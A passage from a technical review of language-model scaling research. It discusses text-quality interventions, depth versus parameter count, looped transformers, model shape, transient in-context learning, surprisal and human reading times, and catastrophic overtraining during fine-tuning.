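Rankings also change for reasons other than repetition. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) prepared 23 versions of a web corpus, 14 with filters and 9 with text rewritten by a language model. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 200 billion tokens, and fitted a separate scaling law to each version. The laws differed in their exponents as well as their coefficients. Curves with different exponents fall at different rates and can cross, so the version that does best in a small experiment may not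 do best in a large one.

The best version of the data depended on whether the comparison held compute or the amount of data constant, and on whether "larger" meant more parameters, more tokens or more compute. The compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter varied by orders of magnitude between versions, so testing every filter at 20 tokens per parameter would favor the versions whose optimal ratio is close to 20. Mixing rewritten and natural text was better than using either alone, but the best proportion changed as models and compute grew.

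Ardalani and colleagues recommend comparing whole scaling curves instead of relying on small experiments. This is sound advice if the curves are reliable, but some of their fits put the irreducible loss implausibly close to zero. Curves with the wrong limits can rank two filters correctly within the range of the experiments but incorrectly beyond it.

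## Depth and parameter count in reasoning and stored knowledge

A deeper transformer usually has more parameters. By the formula 12 × depth × width², each extra layer in a network with a width of 1,024 adds 12.6 million parameters, so 24 layers have twice as many as 12. If the deeper model reasons better, either the extra layers or the extra parameters could be responsible.

Depth and parameter count likely matter for different things. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it produces the next token. Parameter count limits how much the model can store. Researchers have separated the two by making each layer smaller as they add layers, which keeps N constant, and by *looping*, which runs the same layers several times and so adds depth without adding parameters.

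### More layers at the same parameter count

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, studied whether depth helps models combine familiar words and structures in new ways. They kept the width of the hidden states and the size of each attention block fixed, and made room for extra layers by shrinking the hidden layer inside each feed-forward block. A layer of width w with a feed-forward hidden size of f has 4w² + 2wf parameters, so N stays constant as long as depth × (f + 2w) does. Starting from a standard network with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the rule gives these shapes:

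| Layers | Feed-forward hidden size | Share of layer parameters in attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145,408 | 1% |
| 6 | 22,528 | 8% |
| 12 | 10,240 | 17% |
| 24 | 4,096 | 33% |
| 48 | 1,024 | 67% |

The team trained networks with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters on 131 billion tokens each, so N, D and D/N were the same at every depth within a size class. One-layer models had a much higher loss than the best model of their size, by 0.46, 0.62 and 0.69 nats from the smallest size to the largest. Adding a second layer lowered the loss a lot, and going from two layers to four lowered it much less. The best depths for the three sizes were 5, 12 and 24 layers, so larger models benefited from more layers.

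Loss rose again in the deepest models, once the feed-forward hidden size fell below the width. A network with the standard shape reaches that point when its depth doubles, so this design cannot show how very deep networks perform with feed-forward blocks of normal size. Deeper models also have a larger share of their parameters in attention, as the last column of the table shows, and some of the benefit could come from that rather than from depth.

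Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on four tasks. In one, COGS, the model translates sentences into logical formulas. A word like "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Accuracy leveled off after 4 to 6 layers on COGS, and after 2 to 4 on two other tasks, a simplified version of COGS and a set of geography questions. These thresholds were the same at all three model sizes, which suggests that they depend on depth more than on N. The fourth task, turning active sentences into passive ones, gave noisier results. On COGS and its simplified version, depth helped mainly with familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest of the 374-million-parameter models failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training.

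Deeper models also had a lower pretraining loss, which might by itself have improved their generalization. To check, the team fine-tuned each deeper model from the point in pretraining when its loss equaled the final loss of a shallower one. Deeper models still generalized better, up to six layers. They had also seen fewer tokens by that point in pretraining, which strengthens the case that depth itself helped. However, the evidence is limited, because the published comparison covers only COGS at 134 million parameters, with one run per condition.

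### Running the same layers several times

A looped model that runs k layers L times in succession has the parameters of a k-layer network but the depth and compute of a network with k × L layers. The formula C ≈ 6ND no longer holds, since each layer's parameters are used L times per token. A looped model should therefore be compared with both the k-layer network, which has the same N but less depth and compute, and the full-depth network, which has the same depth and compute but more parameters.

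Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, made both comparisons on tasks that take several steps but require little knowledge. One of the tasks is to follow a trail through a string of letters. From the current letter, the model finds the previous occurrence of the same letter and hops to whatever comes right after it. Take the string

a c b a d b c d c

and start from the final c, in position 9. The previous c is in position 7, so the first hop lands on the d in position 8. The previous d is in position 5, so the second hop lands on the b in position 6. The third hop lands on the a in position 4 and the fourth on the c in position 2, so the answer after four hops is c.

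A network that made one hop per layer would need as many layers as hops. But a transformer works on all positions at once, which allows a shortcut:

1. Every position finds its own one-hop destination. Position 9 points to 8, 8 to 6, 6 to 4, and 4 to 2.
2. Every position looks up where its destination points. Position 9 now points to 6, and 6 to 2, which is two hops each.
3. Every position does the same again. Position 9 now points to 2, four hops away.

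Each repetition doubles the distance, so 16 hops take four doublings. The task needs depth because the doublings have to happen in order. Each doubling is the same operation, so one set of weights can perform them all. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer can solve the task for p hops if it runs ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 times. Adding up a list of numbers works similarly, since a network can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

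The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. In the experiments, training found weights that worked about as well as a full-depth network:

| Task | One layer | One layer, looped | Full-depth network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 passes) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| 32 hops through 256 letters | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 passes) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Chains of arithmetic, modulo 7 | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 passes) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

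The full-depth networks had 6 to 12 times as many layer parameters as the looped ones but gained almost nothing from the extra parameters. The difference between the first two columns is harder to interpret because looping adds compute as well as depth. The fixed-N experiments help here because changing a network's shape barely changes its compute.

### Looped language models

Saunshi and colleagues also pretrained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. Their reference model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters.

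| Measure | 4 layers | 4 layers, 6 passes | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.12 | 8.79 | 7.40 |
| Questions answered from memory | 1.8% | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 13.8% | 26.2% | 33.9% |
| Math word problems | 9.7% | 24.8% | 29.3% |
| Simple reasoning tests | 19.4% | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Looping closed about half of the gap to the full-depth model in perplexity and in answering questions from memory, but three-quarters of the gap on math problems. On simple reasoning tests, such as tracing which variable holds which value, the looped model did better than the full-depth model with a sixth as many layer parameters.

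Depth cannot explain that last result, because both models had the same depth, so sharing weights between layers must help in some way. In a further experiment that supports this, Saunshi and colleagues trained the 24-layer model with an extra loss term that pushed its successive four-layer blocks to resemble one another. Perplexity hardly changed (7.38 against 7.40), while accuracy rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on math problems and from 47.5% to 57.2% on the reasoning tests. N, D, depth and compute were the same in this comparison. A weaker version of the term lowered the reasoning score to 42.5%, so the effect is either sensitive to the term's strength or partly noise.

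### How many facts a parameter holds

The tasks above hardly test stored knowledge. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured it directly. The team generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, each with a random gender, birth date, university, major and employer. Because the facts are random, a model cannot guess them from general patterns, and the information in each one is known exactly. A university picked at random from 256, for example, carries 8 bits. The team used the model's loss on the words that state each fact to calculate how many bits it had memorized.

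In one experiment, models with 1 to 40 million parameters saw each biography 1,000 times. They stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether they made one pass through their layers or four. At that rate, a 10-million-parameter model can hold 20 million bits, or 2.5 million facts of 8 bits each, whether its layers run once or four times. The figure applies to facts that a model has seen about a thousand times, and these models are far smaller than commercial models.

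A second test involved little knowledge but a lot of manipulation. The models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, modulo 23, without writing down any intermediate results. With up to 24 operations per expression, accuracy was as follows:

| Distinct layers | One pass | Looped to a depth of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | – |

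In the right-hand column, every looped model has the same depth and compute as the ordinary 12-layer network. The two smallest beat it by a wide margin. All the models had the same training budget, so the 12-layer network might have caught up with more training. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a network with separate weights has to relearn the same procedure in each layer, whereas a looped one learns it once. In their test with chained questions (such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?"), models with more passes needed fewer distinct examples to learn the task, which fits this conjecture.

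Storing and using knowledge are harder to separate on real text. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiment, the four-layer model correctly answered 1.8% of questions from memory without looping and 6.7% with it, using the same number of parameters. If looping adds no storage, the shallow model may have stored more facts than it could retrieve without looping. It may also have stored much less than its capacity, since most facts in web text appear far fewer than a thousand times.

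Zhu and colleagues also trained full-scale looped models, called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and four passes, on 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks, these matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much compute as one pass through 5.6 billion, so looping saves memory but not computation. The comparison models came from other developers and used different training data, which makes it hard to say how much looping contributed.

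Running the smaller Ouro model for more passes than it had in training did not help. Its MMLU score rose from 41% after one pass to 60% after two and 67% after four, then fell to 64% after eight.

### Looping and the data ratio

A looped model gives up parameters, which should cost it most when text is plentiful and N is the bottleneck.

*Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) tested this on its smallest models. The looped version had 136 million parameters, compared with 238 million for an ordinary transformer of the same depth. Only its middle layers were looped, three times. The paper also tested its own variant, Hyperloop, which carries several parallel hidden states from one pass to the next.

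| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter (ordinary model) | Ordinary | Looped | Hyperloop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5B | about 50 | 14.65 | 14.85 | 14.40 |
| 100B | about 400 | 12.15 | 12.56 | 12.19 |

These figures are perplexities. The plain looped model trailed the ordinary transformer by 0.014 nats at 50 tokens per parameter and by 0.033 at 400. Hyperloop went from 0.017 nats ahead to 0.003 behind. Both designs lost about 0.02 nats relative to the ordinary transformer as the data grew eightfold. The additive Chinchilla law predicts a constant gap, so a gap that widens with D fits the coupled laws better. Latent feedback, which adds computation without removing parameters, shows the opposite trend.

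This result covers only one model size, and the size trend at 50 tokens per parameter is irregular. The looped model was ahead in the 1-billion-parameter class (10.02 against 10.19) and behind again in the 2-billion class (8.68 against 8.60). Perplexity is also the only result reported for the longer run, so it is unclear whether looped models keep their advantage in reasoning at high data ratios. Still, most developers train small models on far more than 400 tokens per parameter, and a comparison at 50 makes looping look better than it would at the ratios they use.

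Storing weights in fewer bits slightly reduces the benefit of looping further. Rounding to 4 bits raised the loss of the plain looped model in the 2-billion class by 0.033 nats, compared with 0.013 for the ordinary transformer. Zeitoun and colleagues had suspected that looped layers would be harder to round because they process several times as many inputs during training.

### How large models use their layers

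A deep model could in principle carry out the many dependent steps of a task in successive layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for signs of this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly with ten grade-school math problems. They ran each problem through the model twice, skipping one layer the second time, and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed.

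Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what many later layers did, while skipping one in the second half hardly affected the layers after it, even though it changed the model's prediction about as much. For most layers in the second half, skipping the layer only at earlier token positions made almost no difference at later positions. These layers appear to refine the prediction for the current token without computing anything that the model uses for later tokens.

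If a model solves the parts of a problem in sequence, harder problems should also draw on later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift on competition math problems of rising difficulty or on questions with a rising number of hops. They then fitted a linear map for each pair of layers to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. However, the error measure covers the whole hidden state, so a good match could hide a small but important addition in the larger model.

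Transformers can learn to use more of their layers on problems with more steps. The team found this in 244-million-parameter models it trained from scratch on math problems. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, and stronger still in a design that shares weights between layers. Ordinary pretraining on large amounts of unpredictable text may do little to train a model to use its layers in sequence. A language model can also write out its intermediate steps, so it can work through many steps without needing much depth for any one token.

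### Loss and the number of layers

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, put a number on how much extra layers help. Like *Neural Scaling Universality*, they gave width (w) and depth (ℓ) separate terms in the loss law:

$$L = E + \frac{F}{w^{\phi}} + \frac{H}{\ell^{\psi}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

A fit to about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla results gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 and a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly halves the part of the loss due to limited depth.

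Their explanation is that the layers average out each other's errors. Suppose each of ℓ layers roughly estimates the whole correction the hidden state needs and contributes 1/ℓ of that estimate. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error of the sum shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the excess loss shrinks as 1/ℓ. Measurements on the Pythia models fit this explanation. Most middle layers turn the hidden state by a similar small angle, the angle shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ in deeper models, and successive turns are in nearly unrelated directions.

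To see which mechanisms can produce such a law, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a deeper "teacher" network. When every teacher layer had its own random weights, the students' depth exponent was close to 1, as averaging predicts. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, the students could follow the computation step by step, but their exponent still started near 1 and rose to 3 only with training. An exponent near 1 could therefore mean that a network averages, or that its training stopped too early. Liu and colleagues prefer the averaging explanation because they are interested in trained models, but they do not claim to have ruled out other mechanisms.

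The fit has another weakness. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, plot the widths and depths of earlier research models and commercial ones, and most lie close to a single line. If width is always κ times depth and both exponents are about 1, the two terms merge:

$$\frac{F}{\kappa\ell} + \frac{H}{\ell} = \frac{F/\kappa + H}{\ell}$$

Only the small departures from the line show how much of the loss comes from depth and how much from width. A constant data ratio causes the same difficulty for N and D.

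If both exponents are 1, width and depth should grow in proportion. N then grows as ℓ³, and both terms shrink as $N^{-1/3}$, which is close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. *Neural Scaling Universality* implies a constant width-to-depth ratio of about 37.

### The dispute over the best shape

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, reach a different conclusion. They argue that width should grow almost three times as fast as depth (in terms of exponents), and that beyond a critical depth extra layers raise the loss. They trained 30 models, and these are some of the larger ones:

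| Parameters | Layers | Width | Width ÷ depth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 12 | 2,560 | 213 | 2.847 |
| 1.1B | 24 | 1,792 | 75 | 2.821 |
| 1.1B | 48 | 1,280 | 27 | 2.839 |
| 1.1B | 80 | 1,024 | 13 | 2.978 |
| 3.2B | 16 | 3,840 | 240 | 2.553 |
| 3.1B | 40 | 2,432 | 61 | 2.519 |
| 3.0B | 72 | 1,792 | 25 | 2.681 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 2.298 |
| 6.4B | 64 | 2,816 | 44 | 2.417 |

The last two rows show the main result: the 64-layer model's loss is 0.12 nats higher than the 32-layer model's. The deeper model has 480 million fewer parameters, but the Chinchilla constants predict a difference of only about 0.005 nats from that. (Elsewhere the paper lists slightly more parameters for the deeper model, 7.08 billion against 6.92 billion.) Both models trained on about 140 billion tokens, so neither parameter count nor the amount of training data explains the gap.

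Fahim and Karim used the same peak learning rate and warmup for every shape, so the deep, narrow network's worse result could partly reflect how well those settings suit 64 layers. They also used one random seed throughout and none of the known methods for stabilizing deep networks, which they acknowledge could move the critical depth. Their result shows only that a deep, narrow network did worse under one training recipe.

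Their smaller experiments are less convincing. At a width of 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 layers, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32, and differences of that size from single runs could easily be noise. They present 16 layers with a width of 1,536 as the best shape in their initial sweep, but that model was also the largest in the sweep. Their practical rule limits depth to about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width, which allows 19 layers at a width of 2,432, but their best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 layers at that width.

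The theory also has a problem. Fahim and Karim derive their growth rates for depth and width from a loss that, below the critical depth, depends only on N and D. No shape is better than another under such a loss, because depth and width enter it only through the product depth × width². The two conditions they solve for the best depth and the best width are the same equation. They attribute the harm from extra layers to gradients that fade before reaching the early layers, but they measured the gradients after 1,000 steps, when the learning rate was still warming up. AdamW also largely cancels differences in the overall size of gradients, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small update.

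In the table, model shape has little effect on loss over a wide range. At around 1.1 billion parameters, width-to-depth ratios from 27 to 213 gave losses within 0.026 nats of each other, and only the 64- and 80-layer models were clearly worse. Kaplan and colleagues also found in 2020 that loss depends only weakly on shape within reasonable limits.

McLeish and colleagues built the Gemstones suite to study shape with better controls. Its 22 models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens, using a rule to adjust the learning rate and initial weights to its size and shape. In this suite, deeper models reached a lower loss and made fewer benchmark errors for the same number of operations. They also took considerably longer to train with common software, because each layer has to wait for the one before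 it. Petty and colleagues had also found that time per step rose linearly with depth at constant N. The best shape can therefore depend on whether a developer measures training in operations or in hours.

McLeish and colleagues also warn about recommendations based on fitted curves, including their own. They used one fitting method on the same set of runs to estimate how fast the best parameter count grows with compute. The exponent was 0.46 with all checkpoints, 0.80 with only those after 120 billion tokens, and 0.60 with models whose learning rate had decayed. Fitting a subset of the Chinchilla results based on five model sizes similarly moved the exponent from 0.51 to 0.61. These exponents describe how to divide compute between parameters and data, but advice about width and depth rests on similar fits, often with fewer models. Gemstones has only three shapes at each of the larger sizes.

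*Don't Be Lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the learning-rate problem with a method called CompleteP. It scales each layer's contribution to the hidden state by one over the depth and adjusts the optimizer's settings to match, so that settings tuned on a shallow network also suit a deep one. The paper reports that CompleteP saves 12% to 34% of compute compared with the best earlier method and keeps a wider range of width-to-depth ratios efficient. If changing only the scaling rules can make deep networks competitive, some of the penalty for depth in experiments with one fixed learning rate comes from the training recipe. Repeating the 32- and 64-layer comparison with CompleteP and several random seeds would show how much of the 0.12 nats is due to depth.

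## Behaviour that changes as training continues

Two models with the same parameter count and shape can behave differently because one trained for longer. Researchers usually measure a behaviour once, at the end of a run whose length they chose for other reasons, often cost. If the behaviour rises and then falls during training, their conclusion depends on when they stopped. Researchers overturned one finding about how models learn from examples in a prompt by training for much longer, and another about human reading times by looking at earlier checkpoints. Longer pretraining can also make a model worse after fine-tuning, although researchers disagree about whether the extra text is the cause.

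### In-context learning that fades

*In-context learning* is the use of examples in the prompt to do a new task, without any change to the weights. A language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually translate the fourth. Researchers first noticed this ability in GPT-3, which was not trained specifically for it. They generally assumed that a model would keep the ability once it appeared.

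In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence has eight images, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image whose label the network must predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, usually in a different drawing. Three others show a second character, so the network can't succeed by choosing the most frequent label. Every character keeps its label throughout training, so the network can either find a matching image in the sequence and copy its label, or memorize the label of every character.

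The team tested for the two strategies separately. To test for copying, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each new sequence, so memorized labels were useless and a random guess was right half the time. To test for memorization, they removed the matching character from the sequence.

In 2022, Chan and colleagues studied what kind of data produces in-context learning. They stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the ability had peaked in the conditions that favored it most. Singh and colleagues used almost the same setup but ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Accuracy on the copying test peaked and then declined until the ability was gone, while accuracy on the memorization test rose slowly. The training loss fell the whole time, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

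The 2022 experiments had also shown some fading, but only when some of the training sequences contained no matching image. Copying cannot solve those sequences, so the network had to memorize. In the longer runs, the ability faded even though copying could solve every training sequence.

The ability peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in a 12-layer one, and it declined at about the same speed at every depth. In wider networks, it peaked higher and declined more slowly. The effect of dataset size depended on whether the extra images showed new characters or more drawings of the same ones. Of two datasets with 256,000 images each, the one with 12,800 characters in 20 drawings each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than the one with 1,600 characters in 160 drawings each. This may be because each character appears less often in training when there are more of them, which makes the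 labels harder to memorize.

### Competition between two strategies

Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that copying and memorization compete for space in the hidden states. Copying fades more slowly in wider networks, which fits this idea, but wider networks might also be better at copying. The team trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two strategies. Extra width consistently helped memorization and had no consistent effect on copying, so reduced competition probably explains the slower fading. Applying weight decay only to the attention layers did not stop the fading, but applying it to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder slowed it. Earlier research had found that feed-forward layers store much of what a model memorizes.

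*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) later corrected part of this account. It examined a two-layer network without feed-forward blocks. Each sequence gave the network two labelled images and a third to classify. The strategy that eventually took over was a hybrid in which the network used the labels in the sequence to narrow down the options, ignored which image each label belonged to, and chose between those labels from memory.

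Swapping labels shows which strategy is dominant. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. The test sequence shows X with 25 and Y with 24, followed by another X. A network that copies the label shown with the matching image answers 25, and one that uses the hybrid strategy answers 24. The network first gave the copied answer and later the memorized one, and both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

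The two strategies share most of the second layer but compete for the first. First-layer attention heads initially linked each label to the image preceding it, then switched to attending to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into checkpoints from after the initial learning phase, behaviour hardly changed. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the shift from copying to the hybrid strategy stopped. They argue that copying appears because the slowly developing hybrid strategy helps to build the second layer that copying needs.

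### When the ability lasts

In the 2023 experiments, a penalty on large weights stopped the fading for as long as the runs lasted, although the network then memorized very little. Too strong a penalty brought the fading back. In the 2025 experiments, copying persisted when the sequence contained the exact drawing to be classified. A likely reason is that attention matches different drawings of a character only approximately, so copying leaves a small error that memorized labels can remove. When the drawings are identical, there is less error to remove.

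*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also reports synthetic experiments in which the ability might not fade at all. According to its theory, the outcome depends on how hard the task is to solve from context and how hard it is from memory. That fits the other results, because adding characters, changing the drawings and penalizing large weights all change the relative difficulty of the two strategies.

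It is less clear how far this applies to language models. Natural text has a large vocabulary with a very uneven distribution, in which a few words are common and many are rare. In the image task, a moderately uneven distribution greatly delayed the peak and slowed the decline, while an extreme one prevented in-context learning altogether. Singh and colleagues suggest that the unevenness of natural text may be why nobody had documented the fading in large language models by 2023. If so, it could still appear with longer training.

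In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found a narrower kind of fading in real language models. They studied the MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. At many checkpoints, they trained a small classifier to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's hidden states. They then tested it on sentences of the form "The X is Y", with random vectors in place of the embeddings of X and Y, so that only a word's position revealed whether it was a noun. Accuracy rose early in training and fell to chance by the end. The team saw similar fading in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

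For familiar words, context lost its value much more slowly. As training continued, the classifier gained less from using a middle layer instead of the embedding alone, though this advantage shrank later for rare words than for common ones. When words were swapped, as in "The happy is dog", the models relied increasingly on the word rather than its position.

These experiments show that models rely more on memorized information about words as training continues, but not that they lose the ability to follow examples in a prompt. Telling nouns from adjectives is a small part of language, and memorized information is usually right for words the model knows well. In practice, the change mainly hurts performance on new and very rare tokens. Anand and colleagues prevented the loss in a small synthetic task by periodically resetting the embeddings during training, which stops the network from depending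 on them.

### Model size and human reading times

Psychologists use language models to study how people read. Readers tend to slow down at unexpected words, and a model provides a measure of how unexpected a word is, called *surprisal*. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the word. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

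To test a model, researchers first predict reading times from simple facts such as word length and position in the sentence. They then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the fit improves. Early studies, which trained their own small models, found that models with better next-word predictions also fitted reading times better. Later work on GPT-2 found the opposite.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) confirmed the later result on 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The study used the reading times of 181 people who read ten stories and the eye movements of ten people who read newspaper editorials. Within every family, each increase in size made the fit worse on both datasets.

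Oh and Schuler also considered whether the amount of training text could be responsible. OPT models fitted reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size, and they were trained on an estimated 180 billion tokens, compared with 15 billion for GPT-2. But the GPT-Neo models, trained on about 247 billion tokens, did no better than OPT. Oh and Schuler concluded that beyond a certain amount of text, data may matter less than parameter count.

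The comparison was a weak test of the effect of data quantity. Models in the same family had all trained on the same text, so the amount varied only between families, which also differed in the content of their text. Every model was fully trained, so the comparison did not cover the early part of training.

### The best fit comes early in training

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, used saved checkpoints to evaluate eight Pythia models throughout training. Most of the models fitted reading times best after 1,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, when there was no systematic relationship between size and fit. After 143,000 steps, or 300 billion tokens, each larger model fitted worse than the next smaller one.

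Parameter count therefore matters only after enough training. Its effect is strong among the final models but absent at 2 billion tokens. By these figures, even the GPT-2 models in the 2022 study had trained on about seven times as much text as the best-fitting Pythia checkpoints, so every model in that study was probably past its point of best fit.

Most of the models peaked at the same checkpoint, even though their data ratios differed widely. At 2 billion tokens, the smallest Pythia model had seen 30 tokens per parameter and the largest only 0.17. The best stopping point therefore follows the number of tokens or steps much more closely than the data ratio. Pythia's batches are all the same size, so the experiment cannot separate tokens from steps.

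The figure of 2 billion tokens is approximate because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints after 512, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so the true peak could be anywhere between about 1 and 4 billion. Oh and Schuler note that controlling for word frequency might also shift the peak. These checkpoints were saved partway through longer training runs.

A second experiment showed that a model can also be too small. Oh and Schuler trained eight more models, the largest the same size as the smallest Pythia model, for 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens). The two largest again peaked at 1,000 steps. Some of the smaller ones peaked at about 2,000 steps and then hardly changed. By the end, a model with two layers and a width of 192 (about 0.9 million parameters outside its embeddings) fit best, and both larger and smaller models did worse.

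These results explain why the older studies disagreed. Better prediction improves the fit to reading times in small models with little training, which are still approaching the peak, but worsens it in large, fully trained models, which are past it. When Oh and Schuler plotted fit against perplexity, models of different sizes formed one continuous curve. More parameters and more training text seem to worsen the fit in the same way, by making the model better than people at predicting the next word.

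In the 2022 study, people took longer to read nouns, adjectives and names than the models predicted, and the gap grew with model size. A large model has been trained on enough text to predict a particular name where an ordinary reader would not expect it. Oh, Yue and Schuler proposed in 2024 that word frequency explains the effects of both size and training. Models learn to predict rare words late in training, and larger models learn to predict them more accurately, while people continue to find them surprising.

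A 2026 explanation is based on simple word-sequence statistics, such as how often a word follows the one or two before it. If reading times mostly reflect these statistics, a model should fit reading times best while its predictions still resemble the statistics, and less well once it makes good use of more distant context. The two explanations are compatible, because short sequences containing a rare word are themselves rare, so a model that predicts the word well must be using more than these statistics.

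### Fine-tuning after longer pretraining

Both earlier cases concern a model before fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

Springer and colleagues found that pretraining on more text always improved the model before fine-tuning, but could make it worse afterwards. After fine-tuning on a collection of assistant conversations, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on science questions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this effect *catastrophic overtraining*.

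The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be more robust, but this one had also seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model's decline began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on the data ratio, the 7-billion-parameter model would not reach that point until about 17 trillion tokens, and many released models with fewer than a billion parameters would already be past it.

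The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones had also trained at a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, the team trained separate models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

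Springer and colleagues call this growing fragility *progressive sensitivity*. Early in pretraining, additional tokens improve the model more than they increase the damage from later changes to the weights. Eventually the damage grows faster than the improvement, and more pretraining leaves the model worse after those changes. This happens earlier when the changes are larger. Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate can delay it, but may leave the model worse at the new task. Even with the learning rate tuned for the new task, the 30-million-parameter model's perplexity on its original type of text eventually rose with more pretraining for four of six fine-tuning tasks. Its perplexity on the new task itself rose for two.

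A simple theoretical model shows how this could happen. A two-layer linear network learns the patterns in its data in order of strength, from strongest to weakest. Let d be the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise later added to each weight. Learning a pattern of strength σ then changes the noisy network's expected loss by about

$$2d\gamma^{2}\sigma - \sigma^{2}$$

The first term is the extra damage from having another pattern for the noise to disturb, and the second is the improvement from learning that pattern. Once the pattern's strength σ falls below 2dγ², learning it makes the noisy network worse. If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning a pattern of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.2, while learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025. The formula shows that longer training can be enough to cause the problem in a linear network, but it doesn't show that longer training is the cause in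 a language model.

### Learning-rate decay as the cause

All the small models finished at a learning rate of zero, but longer runs still spent more steps at low rates. The same ambiguity between data and learning rate arose over damage from rounding the weights, where learning-rate decay explained much of what had looked like an effect of data. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) propose a similar explanation for fine-tuning.

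Their argument, like the one about rounding, depends on how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, and κ is the curvature in that direction, the loss on the original text rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^{2}\,\kappa$$

The learning rate limits how large the sharpness κ can become. In a bowl-shaped valley, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηκ, where η is the learning rate. If κ is above 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time, and training leaves the valley. Cutting the learning rate tenfold therefore allows valleys ten times as sharp. Language model training uses noisier updates and AdamW, so the limit applies only loosely.

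Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of five open models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, were trained at a constant learning rate until a final decay. Their sharpness stayed flat until the decay began, then rose steeply. When the team fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different stages of training, forgetting also jumped at the start of the decay.

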